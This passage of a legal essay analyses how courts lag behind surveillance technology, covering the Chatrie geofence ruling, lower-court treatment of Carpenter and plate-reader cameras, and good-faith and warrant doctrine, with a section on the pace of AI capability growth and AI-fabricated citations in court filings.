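| GPS trackers (*Jones*) | By 1999 | Autumn 2005 | January 2012 | At least 12 | 6 |
| Cell-site records (*Carpenter*) | By 1999 | 2011 | June 2018 | At least 18 | 7 |
| Geofences (*Chatrie*) | 2016 | June 2019 | June 2026 | About 10 | 7 |

The dates of first use are the least certain. New York's police were tapping telephones by about 1895. The dates for thermal imagers and GPS trackers are those of early court rulings, a Hawaii case about a house and a federal appeal about a Toyota, so police must have started using them earlier. The date for cell-site records comes from the Baltimore murder investigation of Adnan Syed, in which detectives obtained tower data in early 1999. *Katz* discarded *Olmstead*'s rule, though it was not strictly a wiretap case.

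The figures in the last column are more reliable, and they show no sign that courts are getting faster. The four modern cases took six to nine years from the events at issue to the ruling, compared with three or four for the two wiretap cases. *Kyllo* was especially slow because the appeals court sent the case back for more evidence about what the imager could detect, and a panel of that court later ruled for Kyllo, then withdrew its opinion and ruled against him.

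The table understates the typical delay because it includes only techniques the Supreme Court has ruled on, which leaves out cell-site simulators. But it overstates the delay in some parts of the country, where a lower court's rule can bind police well before the Supreme Court decides. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held in *United States v. Smith* that geofence warrants were unconstitutional. An officer in Houston therefore had a binding rule almost two years before one in Richmond, Virginia, and a stricter rule than the Supreme Court has yet set.

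### The life of the Google geofence warrant

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. The Supreme Court's account gives 982 for 2018 and more than 11,000 for 2020. The warrant that led to Chatrie dates from June 2019, in the middle of this growth. By the time a trial judge found it unconstitutional, in March 2022, the technique had become routine. (She admitted the evidence anyway, on grounds of good faith.)

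Google announced in December 2023 that it would move users' location histories onto their own devices. A three-judge appeal panel ruled in July 2024 that no search had taken place. The full Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, reheard the case and affirmed the conviction in a one-sentence ruling on 30 April 2025. Google finished moving the histories in July 2025. The Supreme Court took the case in 2026, heard argument on 27 April and ruled on 29 June.

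Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber had also received geofence warrants, but Google was the only company known to answer them. The Court ruled on the practice roughly a year after Google had stopped doing so.

Alito thought this was reason enough to dismiss the appeal. The Court was ruling on a "now-obsolete" procedure, he wrote, and it normally avoids questions that will soon stop mattering. He thought this practice made particular sense for surveillance, because the Court's decisions have depended on details such as a device's precision, cost, prevalence and conspicuousness, which vary by technology.

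But he weakened the charge a few paragraphs later by complaining that the majority had made sweeping statements with consequences far beyond the geofence. Both complaints can be true, but the second matters more to everyone except Chatrie. The holding extends beyond Google's records, just as *Carpenter* turned out to extend beyond cell-site records. Precedents in this area regularly outlast the equipment involved, and lawyers were still arguing about *Knotts*, a case about a beeper, 43 years after it was decided.

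The objection that rulings are obsolete by the time they arrive is stronger for the question of whether the warrant was valid, which the Fourth Circuit must still decide. Google no longer operates the protocol under which officers narrowed 19 phones to nine, so a ruling on how they should have done it may give the next magistrate little guidance.

### The case for waiting

Kerr argues that the Supreme Court should generally wait to rule on a technology until the technology and its uses have stabilized. Judges cannot restore the earlier balance without knowing how far the technology has shifted it, and nobody knows that early on. His main example is *Olmstead*, the first case about wiretapping by federal agents to reach the federal courts. In 1928 the justices could not know how much of private life would move onto the telephone. They got the ruling wrong, and the Court took 39 years to correct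 it. Kerr thinks the Court would probably have reached the right answer sooner if it had not first ruled the wrong way, although he admits that nobody can know.

An early ruling can also be provisional. Kerr reads *Kyllo* this way, since Justice Scalia did not say when a device would become common enough to fall outside his rule. Within ten years, shops were selling infrared thermometers for about $50, and it was no longer clear whether police needed a warrant to use at least the simpler devices. Kerr prefers that courts wait, because waiting leaves room for a legislature, which can write more flexible rules and revise them. In his view, even a tentative ruling may persuade Congress that the courts are already handling the issue.

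*Olmstead* fits that last point poorly. Congress restricted the interception and disclosure of telephone calls in 1934, six years after the Court declined to do so. A ruling that gives people no protection may prompt legislation by making the gap obvious, so Kerr's worry applies best where a court has granted some protection and Congress sees less need to act.

The justices have endorsed similar caution. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a police officer objected when his employer read the text messages on his work pager. The Court assumed that he had some privacy in the messages, ruled against him on narrower grounds, and warned that judges risk error if they say too much about a technology "before its role in society has become clear". Scalia refused to join that passage, calling the changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty". In 2025, in a case about TikTok, the Court again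 urged care with new technologies, so as not to "embarrass the future". The phrase comes from a 1944 case about taxing airliners, and Alito quoted it against the majority in *Chatrie*.

*Davis* has made early mistakes harder to fix because it leaves defendants little reason to challenge a precedent. Kerr concludes that a mistaken precedent could now last longer than *Olmstead* did, and he sees this as another reason for the Court to hold back. But defendants' lack of incentive also weakens his remedy, since waiting works only if someone eventually has a reason to bring the case.

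### What changes while judges wait

Tokson and Waldman (2021) argue in *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* that a technology's role in society does not develop by itself. Companies that profit from data design their products to encourage sharing, and people get used to it. A court that waits to see what the public regards as private is therefore not neutral, because it lets those companies help decide. Meanwhile, the police use the technique without constitutional limits, possibly for decades, since norms rarely settle for good and the next device restarts the wait.

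They also describe "surveillance creep", as when a city installs cameras to manage traffic and later adds facial recognition. No new equipment appears on the street, so the change looks small, and judges have often treated a new use of familiar equipment as harmless. This seems to me the most worrying form of delay for AI, because a software update can change what a camera does without anybody touching it.

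*Chatrie* supports much of this. Under the government's popularity test, Location History users would have had more protection if Google's prompts had persuaded more people to switch it on, and less if they had persuaded fewer. A company's design choices would have set the scope of a constitutional right. During the ten-year wait, officers also followed Google's procedure, and Google ended the practice.

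Kerr's objection still holds in one respect, because a court ruling in 2017 on a handful of warrants might have approved them because few people used the service. Tokson and Waldman propose making early rulings easier to revise by giving precedents about new technology less binding force. That would reduce the harm from a mistake like *Olmstead*, but police and magistrates could not fully rely on the rule.

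### Fourteen months of AI progress

Kerr's advice assumes that a technology eventually settles, and AI shows little sign of doing so. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

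*Chatrie* took 14 months to go from the full Fourth Circuit to a Supreme Court judgment. At the start of that period, OpenAI's o3 was one of the strongest public models, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) put its time horizon at around 110 minutes. By early March 2026, before the justices had heard argument, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, more than six times as long, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). At the doubling rate METR reported in November, the horizon would grow roughly fifteenfold over the full 14 months.

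The individual figures are rough. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, though even 5.3 hours is almost three times o3's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so some gains on the scale require little improvement in ability. Both horizons in the *Chatrie* comparison are longer than thirty minutes.

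The length of software tasks that AI can complete is only a proxy for surveillance power. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cautions that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task, and the original measurements covered only software and research. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful. What the police can learn about someone depends at least as much on cameras, databases, budgets and access, and a plate reader can log a car without a model capable of long tasks.

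The proxy is better for the later steps of surveillance. Joining two databases, writing the queries and following up thousands of matches is largely software work that used to need staff. A success rate of one in two would be far too low to justify an arrest, but a department looking for leads might accept it.

Fast progress in AI makes some rulings outdated sooner than others. The rule in *Chatrie* survives better models because it applies no matter how capable the software that later analyzes the location records is. A rule that depends on what a device can do, or on how many people own one, needs rechecking whenever those facts change. The rule in *Kyllo* needed rechecking within a decade, and an equivalent rule about AI might need it within a year.

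### Whether AI speeds up the courts

AI could in principle shorten the delay by helping lawyers and judges work faster. In July 2025, American federal courts received interim guidance that allowed judges and their staff to experiment with AI but warned them against delegating decisions to it. Early results were mixed at best. That same month, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations, and both cases needed a second round of work. The judges later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other.

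Lawyers and people representing themselves have added to the workload. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of rulings that deal with material invented by AI, and it held hundreds of entries by the end of 2025. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The opposing lawyer or the judge usually has to look up every one of those citations. These cases are evidence of wasted effort, but they don't measure whether courts as a whole have become slower, and a count of bad filings leaves out the competent ones that AI helped to produce.

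The timetable in *Chatrie* suggests that faster drafting would help only modestly. About 33 months passed between the warrant and the trial judge's ruling. The appeal panel ruled 28 months later, the full court almost ten months after that, and the Supreme Court finished after another 14. Much of that time went on hearings, expert evidence, queues and deliberation among judges who disagreed.

AI might help more with the cases that never reach a ruling. A public defender with too many clients could use it to spot signs in a police report that officers used an undisclosed device, or to draft the property argument that Carpenter's lawyers left out. But AI cannot give a client a reason to turn down an offer of probation.

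## How lower courts apply a new ruling: the plate reader cases

*Chatrie* settled a dispute about phone location records but left open whether police need a warrant to look up a car's past movements in a plate reader database. A driver who objects to such a search therefore has to persuade a trial judge to extend the ruling by analogy. Until the Supreme Court or the region's appeals court rules on the technique, trial judges may consider one another's decisions but do not have to follow them, so two judges in the same courthouse can reach opposite results.

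### What lower courts did with *Carpenter*

The fullest record of how lower courts apply a new ruling concerns *Carpenter*, the 2018 decision on cell-site records. For *The Aftermath of Carpenter* (2022), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, collected all 857 federal and state judgments that applied *Carpenter* between June 2018 and March 2021. He coded each one by hand to identify the factors that drove the results. His summary, *The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States* (2022), lists three: how revealing the data was, how much of it the government collected, and whether the person had disclosed it voluntarily.

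Tokson reported in Lawfare, an online legal publication, that lower courts had largely embraced *Carpenter* and almost never criticised it openly. They could easily have ignored it, since Chief Justice Roberts called it narrow, and some judges did read it as narrowly as they could. The good-faith exception had an enormous practical effect, because it let prosecutors use evidence police had gathered in reliance on the older law.

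The figure of 857 overstates the amount of new law. Tokson's preliminary counts in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* covered about 550 decisions, and only 139 of those used *Carpenter* to reach a novel conclusion about a search. Judges weighed the amount of data in 71 of the 139. None of the other 68 rejected that approach, but many were cursory opinions that found no search and cited *Carpenter*'s statement that its decision was narrow.

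Judges who agreed that the amount of data mattered disagreed on how much police could collect without a warrant. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a law review survey of the same period, describes one court that allowed police to obtain two days of cell-site records without a warrant and another that required a warrant for three days, because it thought the difference between three days and the seven in *Carpenter* was trivial. A third court found that less than three hours of live phone tracking was not a search. A fourth refused to measure the amount at all, because deciding case by case would cause "practical problems". Police could not have worked out a time limit from these rulings. *Chatrie* has since removed the need for one where officers ask a company for a phone's location history, but that took five more years.

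### Twenty-six rulings for the police

Tokson's count ends before most of the plate reader litigation. In a February 2026 brief for Georgia and 15 other states, the Office of the Georgia Attorney General listed 26 federal rulings and asserted that every one rejected the comparison between plate readers and the phone tracking in *Carpenter*. The states were arguing for the police, and their list counts one Florida dispute twice and includes a Montana decision from 2015, three years before *Carpenter*. Correcting for both leaves 24 separate cases with the same result. Half of the 26 rulings date from January 2025 or later.

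The most detailed of the plate reader cases is *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Two residents who had committed no crime, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued over the 176 cameras that the city operates under a contract with Flock Safety, the leading supplier. Judge Mark Davis held that they had standing to challenge the photographing of their cars and the storage of data on their movements, because both were happening continually. They lacked standing to challenge searches of the database, because nobody had searched it for them or was likely to.

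Davis compared Norfolk's cameras with the phone tracking in *Carpenter* and an aerial surveillance programme in Baltimore, both of which courts had already restricted. In Baltimore, planes photographed about 90 per cent of the city for up to 12 hours a day, and the police kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, but officers could follow a dot home. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, whose rulings bind Davis, held that using those images was a search.

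The Norfolk cameras produced much less location data. They matched each plaintiff's full plate two or three times a day on average, while Timothy Carpenter's phone generated 101 location points a day. When the cameras caught a plaintiff's car more than once in a day, the sightings were typically miles apart and separated by 45 to 50 minutes. The 176 cameras stood in 75 clusters across 66 square miles. Davis compared the result to laying a black sheet with 75 holes in it over the Baltimore photographs. He also noted that a Virginia statute now limits storage to 21 days in most cases, and took this as some indication of what the public considers reasonable.

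The judge ruled for the city. He wrote that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but that in Norfolk the answer was "not today". In a footnote, he acknowledged that a camera on every street corner might bring the case closer to the GPS tracking in *Jones*.

In *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, published by the advocacy group Secure Justice, Parsi objects that the harm begins when the state builds a searchable record, even if no officer searches it. That objection addresses only part of the decision, because Davis also considered what a search could reveal and still found it too little. Parsi also objects that Davis demanded nearly perfect tracking. This second objection has become stronger since *Chatrie*, where the Supreme Court refused to set a minimum amount of data.

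Other courts have reached Davis's result, sometimes on quite different facts. In *Schemel v. City of Marco Island* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled against the plaintiffs even though readers stood at all three bridges to an island, so no resident could drive off it unrecorded. In October 2025, a Virginia state appeals court had considered almost the same Norfolk network, with police keeping the data for 30 days, and also found it less intrusive than the systems in *Carpenter* and Baltimore. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" but refused to exclude the evidence.

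The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, also sided with the police. In *United States v. Porter*, it held in March 2026 that Mississippi police had not conducted a search when they used a plate reader to find a wanted man, who turned out to have a machine gun. Daigle Law Group's *Plate Readers and Plain View* (2026) notes that the case involved historical location data from a networked system, so the ruling covers more than a single roadside sighting.

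### A car with California plates

Three months after *Chatrie*, a federal judge in Oklahoma broke the pattern by ruling a warrantless Flock search unconstitutional. Deputy Freddie Alaniz was parked beside a highway near Tulsa when a Mazda with California plates passed. According to Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, he followed it only because of the plates and ran them through Flock's database, which returned more than 50 records of the car's movements over a month, including a short trip to the California-Arizona border. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) adds that he gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his grounds for the search before he had seen any violation.

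Alaniz then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely. He gave her a warning, told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking, and held her until a police dog arrived. Officers found 91 pounds of methamphetamine, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).

On 1 October Judge Sara Hill ruled that the database search violated the Fourth Amendment and excluded all the evidence police had gathered after it began. She called Flock's system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" and relied on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that experts considered it the most significant application of *Chatrie* so far. But Hill also held that Alaniz had detained Kyle unlawfully while waiting for the dog, so an appeals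 court might uphold the exclusion of the drugs because of the delay alone, without ruling on plate readers.

The next day, a California state judge dismissed *SIREN v. San Jose*, in which two nonprofits had challenged the city's warrantless searches of data from nearly 500 cameras. The judge ruled on a demurrer, which tests whether a complaint states a valid claim before the parties present evidence. The claim rested on California's constitution, so the decision does not strictly contradict Hill's. Nishar and Crocker (2026), writing for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, say in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that they will appeal.

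In November, a defendant in Alabama asked Judge Bill Lewis to follow Hill, and Lewis refused. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that he found her reasoning unpersuasive and said the database provides snapshots, since a camera records only drivers who pass it. He had already ruled for the police in July 2025 in *United States v. Slaybaugh*, another plate reader case, so *Chatrie* had not changed his mind.

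| Case | Decided | Cameras | Sightings of the car | Main authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schmidt* (federal, Virginia) | January 2026 | 176 in 75 clusters | 2 to 3 a day, normally kept for 21 days | *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case | No search |
| *Kyle* (federal, Oklahoma) | 1 October 2026 | Flock's network, over 120,000 nationally | More than 50 in a month | *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* | Search, evidence excluded |
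| *SIREN* (state, California) | 2 October 2026 | Nearly 500 | None, as the suit attacked the whole practice | California constitution | Dismissed |
| Judge Lewis's ruling (federal, Alabama) | November 2026 | Flock's network | "A small amount" of information, in his words | *Knotts* | No search |

State judges have also ruled both ways. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024) describes an Oklahoma judge who excluded plate reader evidence under state law but upheld the search of the car because officers had smelled cannabis. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* cites a Washington appeals court that rejected a challenge in *State v. Simonson*, though Flock has an interest in citing rulings that favor plate readers.

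Tokson sees the recent decisions as a turning point. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026), published on 10 November, he argues that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. The title overstates his support in the federal courts, where the decisions were still heavily against him, and Lewis ruled for the police about two weeks later. But most of the earlier decisions came before *Chatrie*, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems of how judges should rule now.

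### Differences of fact and differences of law

The number of sightings does not explain why Kyle won. Plate readers recorded her car just under twice a day on average, less often than the plaintiffs' cars in Norfolk. In *Slaybaugh*, the police obtained 72 records over 21 days, more than three a day, yet Lewis found no search.

Davis asked what one city's cameras could reveal about people driving around that city, while Hill considered a journey across several states. A few sightings can trace a long trip quite well, because the number of ways to drive from Oklahoma to California is limited. The police had also looked Kyle up, which they never did to Schmidt or Arrington, and Alaniz had almost no reason to look. Strictly, his reasons bear on whether a search was justified, not on whether one took place, but they made it easy to see what police could do if a lookup did not count as a search.

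These differences might reconcile *Kyle* with *Schmidt*, but not with Lewis's ruling in November, because Lewis considered Hill's reasoning and rejected it. The two judges disagree about which precedent governs. Lewis started from *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case, which treats a car's journey on public roads as open to anyone who wants to watch. Hill started from the later phone cases, where the justices worried about cheap, retrospective records of everyone.

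*Chatrie* supports each of them in part. It undermines the argument that police may look because they will find only a few data points. But Justice Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because a phone goes indoors with its owner. Plate readers record cars only on the road. Tokson's three factors also leave the question open. Road sightings are less revealing than a phone's location, and the amount of data varies from driver to driver. Drivers choose to go out in public, but the law requires them to display a plate.

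The judges also disagree about whether to consider how plate readers may spread. Hill warned that they could come to resemble "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". Lewis answered that a court "must rule on the facts as they are", a line from an earlier Virginia case that Davis had quoted too. But plate readers are already spreading, so this restraint is less reasonable here than when nobody knows how a technology will develop. In *Kyllo*, the Supreme Court said that its rule had to take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development. A judge who considers only today's cameras may also have to decide the same dispute again every time a city buys more.

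### Whether the disagreement is useful

There is a good argument for letting trial judges disagree for a while. Each has to give reasons, which an appeals court can compare before it commits a whole region to a rule. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* makes a version of this argument, that common law improves when lower courts have to explain why a type of data should or should not be private. Trials also produce facts. Before *Schmidt*, few people outside the police or Flock knew how often a city's cameras catch an ordinary driver, or how far apart the sightings are.

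Most of the rulings add much less than that. By early 2026, an appeals court could learn nothing new from one more decision that distinguished *Carpenter* because plate readers do not track a car continuously. The cases also do not measure what matters about the policy, such as how many crimes the cameras help solve or how often officers misuse them. When Davis praised experiment in his opinion, he meant experiments by states and cities. According to the Georgia brief, at least 22 states and the District of Columbia have statutes or rules on plate readers.

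For police and drivers, the law was fairly predictable until October 2026, because the police nearly always won. It is less predictable now, especially around Tulsa. Another case in Hill's federal district had been decided the opposite way in August 2025, so a deputy there cannot tell which view the next judge will take.

A rule that depends on how many sightings a search returns would make this worse. An officer who types in a plate does not know whether the database will return three sightings or 50, so he may not learn that he needed a warrant until he has already searched without one.

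Kerr expects this problem to push courts towards the extremes and divide them sharply. In a lecture that Stanford Law School published in November as *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, he argued that the only coherent positions are that using the cameras is always a search or that it never is on public roads. Most people would probably prefer something in between, but a rule based on the number of cameras in a town would encourage police to stay just below the limit.

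Tokson was less worried about such rules when he published his preliminary counts. He wrote that lower courts seemed perfectly capable of telling long surveillance from short, and that nearly every area of law involves similar difficulties in drawing lines. That fairly describes what judges can do after the event. Kerr's objection is more persuasive for plate readers, because police run these searches in seconds, without a judge, and need to know the rule beforehand.

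Appeals courts may soon settle the matter for parts of the country. *Slaybaugh* and *Schemel* were both before the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, when the states filed their brief. *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate* (Bilyk, 2026) reported in September that the federal appeals court in Chicago was about to hear a case about Illinois's cameras. Flock told reporters that it expected prosecutors to appeal in Kyle's case and win. Defendants are appealing too. *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights* (Jones and Freemon, 2026) describes an October appeal by a man connected to five armed robberies in North Texas.

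The Fifth Circuit heard argument in another plate reader case in October. Its judges must normally follow *Porter*, which they decided three months before *Chatrie*, unless the Supreme Court has since changed the law. The new case may therefore depend on whether *Chatrie*, which was about phones, also changed the law on cars.

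## What changes after a court finds a search

A defendant can prove that the police searched him unlawfully and still go to prison because of the evidence they found. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches but sets no penalty for them, so judges created the exclusionary rule, which bars prosecutors from using unlawfully obtained evidence at a criminal trial. The Supreme Court imposed the rule on federal courts in 1914 and on state courts in 1961. It now justifies the rule mainly as a deterrent, since officers who expect to lose the evidence have a reason to follow the law.

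The Supreme Court reversed Charles Katz's conviction in 1967 after finding that the FBI's recording of his calls was an unlawful search. Timothy Carpenter won a similar argument in 2018 but stayed convicted, because an appeals court then held that the FBI had reasonably relied on the statute it used to get his records. Between those two cases, the Supreme Court had created exceptions to the rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence, and they help the police most when a technique is new.

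### When the mistake is reasonable

*United States v. Leon* (1984) established the good-faith exception, which lets courts admit evidence when officers reasonably relied on a warrant that a judge later finds invalid. The theory is that the mistake was the magistrate's and that excluding the evidence would not deter the officers. Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* says that to overcome the exception, a defendant must show that the officers lied to the magistrate or were reckless about the truth, that the magistrate approved the application without really reviewing it, or that the application had so little support or was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would have relied on the warrant.

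Under *Davis*, the case Kerr lost in 2011, courts can admit evidence from a warrantless search if the officers followed binding precedent. Police in Alabama arrested Willie Davis, a passenger in a car, then searched the car and found his gun. The regional appeals court allowed such searches at the time, but the Supreme Court restricted them in another man's case while Davis was appealing. The search broke the new rule, but the justices let the gun stay in evidence, reserving exclusion for deliberate and culpable violations.

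In *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Kerr explains that officers are seldom culpable for trying a technique that no court has ruled on, so its novelty excuses them when someone first challenges it. Judges can then admit the evidence without deciding whether the search was lawful. In two computer search cases, *Ganias* and *Morton*, panels of federal appeals judges ruled on the merits, but the full courts replaced those rulings with decisions based on good faith alone. Kerr says that nobody yet knows the law on those questions.

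Kerr has also tried to start a challenge himself. Investigators can have an internet company preserve a copy of someone's records before getting a warrant, and he drafted a motion arguing that this is often unconstitutional. A defence lawyer only needs to add the client's name and the date, but Kerr has found it almost impossible to get anyone to file the motion.

Kerr's numbers are weaker evidence than his examples. A research assistant found that federal appeals courts issued fewer rulings on the merits of Fourth Amendment claims in 2022 than in 2002 or 1982. Three years out of forty can't establish a trend, and changes in the number of prosecutions or guilty pleas could also explain the difference. The plate reader cases also show that some defendants still bring new arguments. Police usually run those searches without a warrant and, in much of the country, without binding precedent to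 rely on. Defendants therefore have something to gain by challenging the searches, and Melisa Kyle got the evidence against her thrown out.

### Suing the officers

People whom the police never charge have no trial at which to exclude evidence. At least one of the phones that officers followed in *Chatrie* went to or from a hospital. If its owner had nothing to do with the robbery, somehow learned of the tracking and sued for damages, the officers would claim qualified immunity. This doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless earlier case law had clearly established the right they violated.

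She would almost certainly lose. The officers acted in June 2019, and nearly six years later the judges of the regional appeals court still split evenly on whether there had been a search. She would find it very hard to argue that the answer had been clear to a detective in Virginia. The judge could also dismiss her suit on immunity grounds without deciding whether the search was lawful, which the Supreme Court approved in 2009. That would leave the law unsettled for the next person who sued.

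Immunity protects only individual officials, and only from damages, so it doesn't protect a city or prevent a judge from ordering a practice to stop. The two Norfolk drivers could therefore get a ruling on the city's cameras, although they lost.

### Was *Chatrie* an advisory opinion?

The trial judge in *Chatrie* found the warrant unlawful but admitted the data on good-faith grounds. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Chatrie* (2025) upheld that result but settled nothing else. The decision ran to 126 pages, Boleman (2025) reported, and only Judge Roger Gregory did not vote to affirm. The chief judge explained that "judicial modesty sometimes counsels that we not make grand constitutional pronouncements" (quoted in EDRM's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered*).

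Chatrie asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment and whether the good-faith exception should apply. The Court agreed to hear only the first question. It then held that the police had conducted a search, and left the warrant's validity and the good-faith question to the Fourth Circuit.

Alito called this an advisory opinion, one that cannot affect the parties' rights and that federal courts may not issue. Chatrie could get relief only if the evidence was excluded, and a majority of the Fourth Circuit had already found that the police had acted in good faith. Nothing in the new opinion was relevant to the exceptions to *Leon*'s good-faith rule. Alito argued that even if the warrant proved defective, no officer could have predicted it, because the Supreme Court had never explained how to write a warrant for this kind of data. He would have dismissed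 the appeal or affirmed on good-faith grounds.

Justice Kagan replied in a footnote that the Supreme Court had jurisdiction, as Alito conceded, because the Fourth Circuit could still reconsider good faith and give Chatrie relief. A case becomes moot only when relief is impossible, not when it is merely unlikely. She also pointed out that *Leon* allows courts to decide the constitutional question first, partly "to guide future action by law enforcement officers and magistrates".

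Kagan's legal argument is stronger than Alito's, but Alito is probably right about what will happen to Chatrie. Only Justice Thomas joined this part of the dissent. Justice Barrett, who also thought there was no search, was satisfied with the decision to hear the case, according to the UNC School of Government.

Courts also have a practical reason to decide cases this way. If they always stopped at the question of good faith, the law would stay unsettled, and every later officer could plead good faith too. Kerr, who filed a brief supporting the government, guesses that the justices limited the appeal for this reason, to force the lawyers and themselves to address the merits. He doesn't think the arrangement is ideal, and in Columbia Law School's *Two Rights Don't Make a Remedy* he describes the prospect as "Fourth Amendment litigation without stakes".

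### A warrant without a suspect

The case is now back before the Fourth Circuit, which has received supplemental briefs and set the case for argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (20 October 2026). Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad. In a post for Reason, *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie*, Kerr raises the possibility of a "Chatrie II" in the Supreme Court.

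The judges have to decide what probable cause and particularity mean when the police have a crime scene and no suspect. The government argued that it had probable cause to believe Google held information that would help solve the robbery. That standard is easy to meet, since the same is true of most crimes committed near people with phones. If meeting it is enough, the limits written into the warrant have to provide nearly all the protection.

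Whether those limits can be enough depends on what the police are searching. In *Smith*, the Fifth Circuit treated the search as one of Google's whole database, because Google had to look through every account with Location History to find the few relevant phones. The police had reason to suspect almost none of those users, and a more carefully drafted warrant would not change that. The court still admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Chatrie made a similar argument, comparing the first step of the warrant in his case to a general warrant, the kind of open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment's framers meant to abolish.

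Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, argued that a geofence warrant can be particular enough if it is sufficiently limited in time and space. On this view, the search covers the circle around the credit union for an hour, much as an ordinary warrant covers a building. Kagan gave him some support, citing his brief and writing that particularity typically depends on matters such as the area and duration of a search. EDRM also points to a Texas decision upholding a narrow geofence warrant. But the comparison with a building has a weakness, because a geofence collects data only about the people inside it. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a warrant to search a tavern did not let officers search the customers, because the officers had no reason to suspect each of them.

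The later steps are harder to defend, and even Kerr thought it unclear whether the second step was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held both unlawful. The promise that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list did not require them to narrow it at all, and the warrant gave no criteria for doing so. In her view, officers could therefore collect more sensitive data without showing a magistrate probable cause for it.

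This objection is easier to answer than the one in *Smith*. A warrant could limit officers to following phones that entered from the direction of the church and left within five minutes of the robbery, or officers could go back to the magistrate before each step. Such a rule could outlast Google's procedure, because police could use the same stages with any company's records. Solove (TeachPrivacy, 2026) thinks geofence warrants are unconstitutional but expects the Supreme Court to take perhaps eight or ten years to return to the question.

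### Three minutes with a magistrate

Sending officers back to a magistrate helps only if the magistrate reads the application closely. Solove quotes research finding that 98 per cent of warrant reviews eventually end in approval, that over 93 per cent of applications succeed the first time, and that the median review takes three minutes. He concludes that warrants "really don't offer much protection".

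The approval rate alone doesn't prove that magistrates approve applications without looking at them, because they would also approve nearly everything if officers and prosecutors had already dropped the weak ones. The gap between 93 and 98 per cent suggests that most of the applications that failed at first went through later. Officers may have improved them or simply resubmitted them. To find out, someone would have to reread the applications and judge how many deserved to fail.

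The review time is more troubling. Three minutes may be enough for a warrant that names one flat and one stolen laptop, but it is probably too little to work through a three-step procedure for tracking strangers and notice that the word "attempt" leaves the police free to track them all.

A warrant also helps protect police evidence from exclusion. After *Chatrie*, an officer who gets a phone's location history with a subpoena will struggle to claim good faith. If the officer gets a warrant, prosecutors can usually use the evidence under *Leon*, even if a court later finds the warrant too broad. For some defendants, the main effect of the ruling will therefore be that police get a warrant, which magistrates nearly always approve, and the evidence becomes harder to exclude.

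The warrant requirement still does some good, most of which an approval rate doesn't measure. Officers have to state under oath what they want and why, and the defence can later read what they wrote. Kagan noted that if obtaining location data were not a search, there would be no warrant to limit what the police could demand. The requirement would also stop some requests before they reached a magistrate. Deputy Alaniz's stated reasons for looking up Kyle's car, for example, would not have been enough for a warrant.

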